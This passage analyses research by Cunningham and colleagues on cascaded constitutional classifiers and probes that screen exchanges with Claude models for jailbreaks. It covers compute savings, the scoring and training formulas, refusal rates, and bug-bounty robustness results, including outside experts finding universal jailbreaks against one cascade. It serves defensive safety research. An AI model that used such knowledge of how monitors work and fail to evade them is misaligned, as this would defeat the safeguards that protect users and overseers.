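The third system fits the cascade formula. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so it should account for 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, as Cunningham and colleagues report. With that split, making the first stage more efficient reduces compute far more than improving the second. The whole system uses 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a factor of 3 comes from a newer, more efficient large classifier rather than from the cascade.

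In the last system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the raw outputs of both:

$$z = 0.55 \, z_{probe} + 0.45 \, z_{classifier}$$

The second stage adds to the probe's evidence instead of replacing it. This works well because the two stages' errors are less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. In tests on earlier attacks, the probe combined with a small classifier missed fewer attacks than two classifiers did, although the probe alone raised more false alarms on harmless science questions.

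Training the probe required some care, because each label covers a whole exchange and the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may start with a polite greeting, and ordinary training would teach the probe that the greeting is suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens and then give each position $t$ a weight in the training loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

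where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it isn't penalised for treating the greeting as harmless. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight. The labels themselves came from a larger classifier as scores between 0 and 1, but ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about equally well.

The claimed fortyfold saving in compute is relative to the compute-heavy single classifier, and the saving over the first generation is about 29-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the first generation refused 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in compute is therefore much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

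The robustness figures are also uncertain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants found none for the small-and-large cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.
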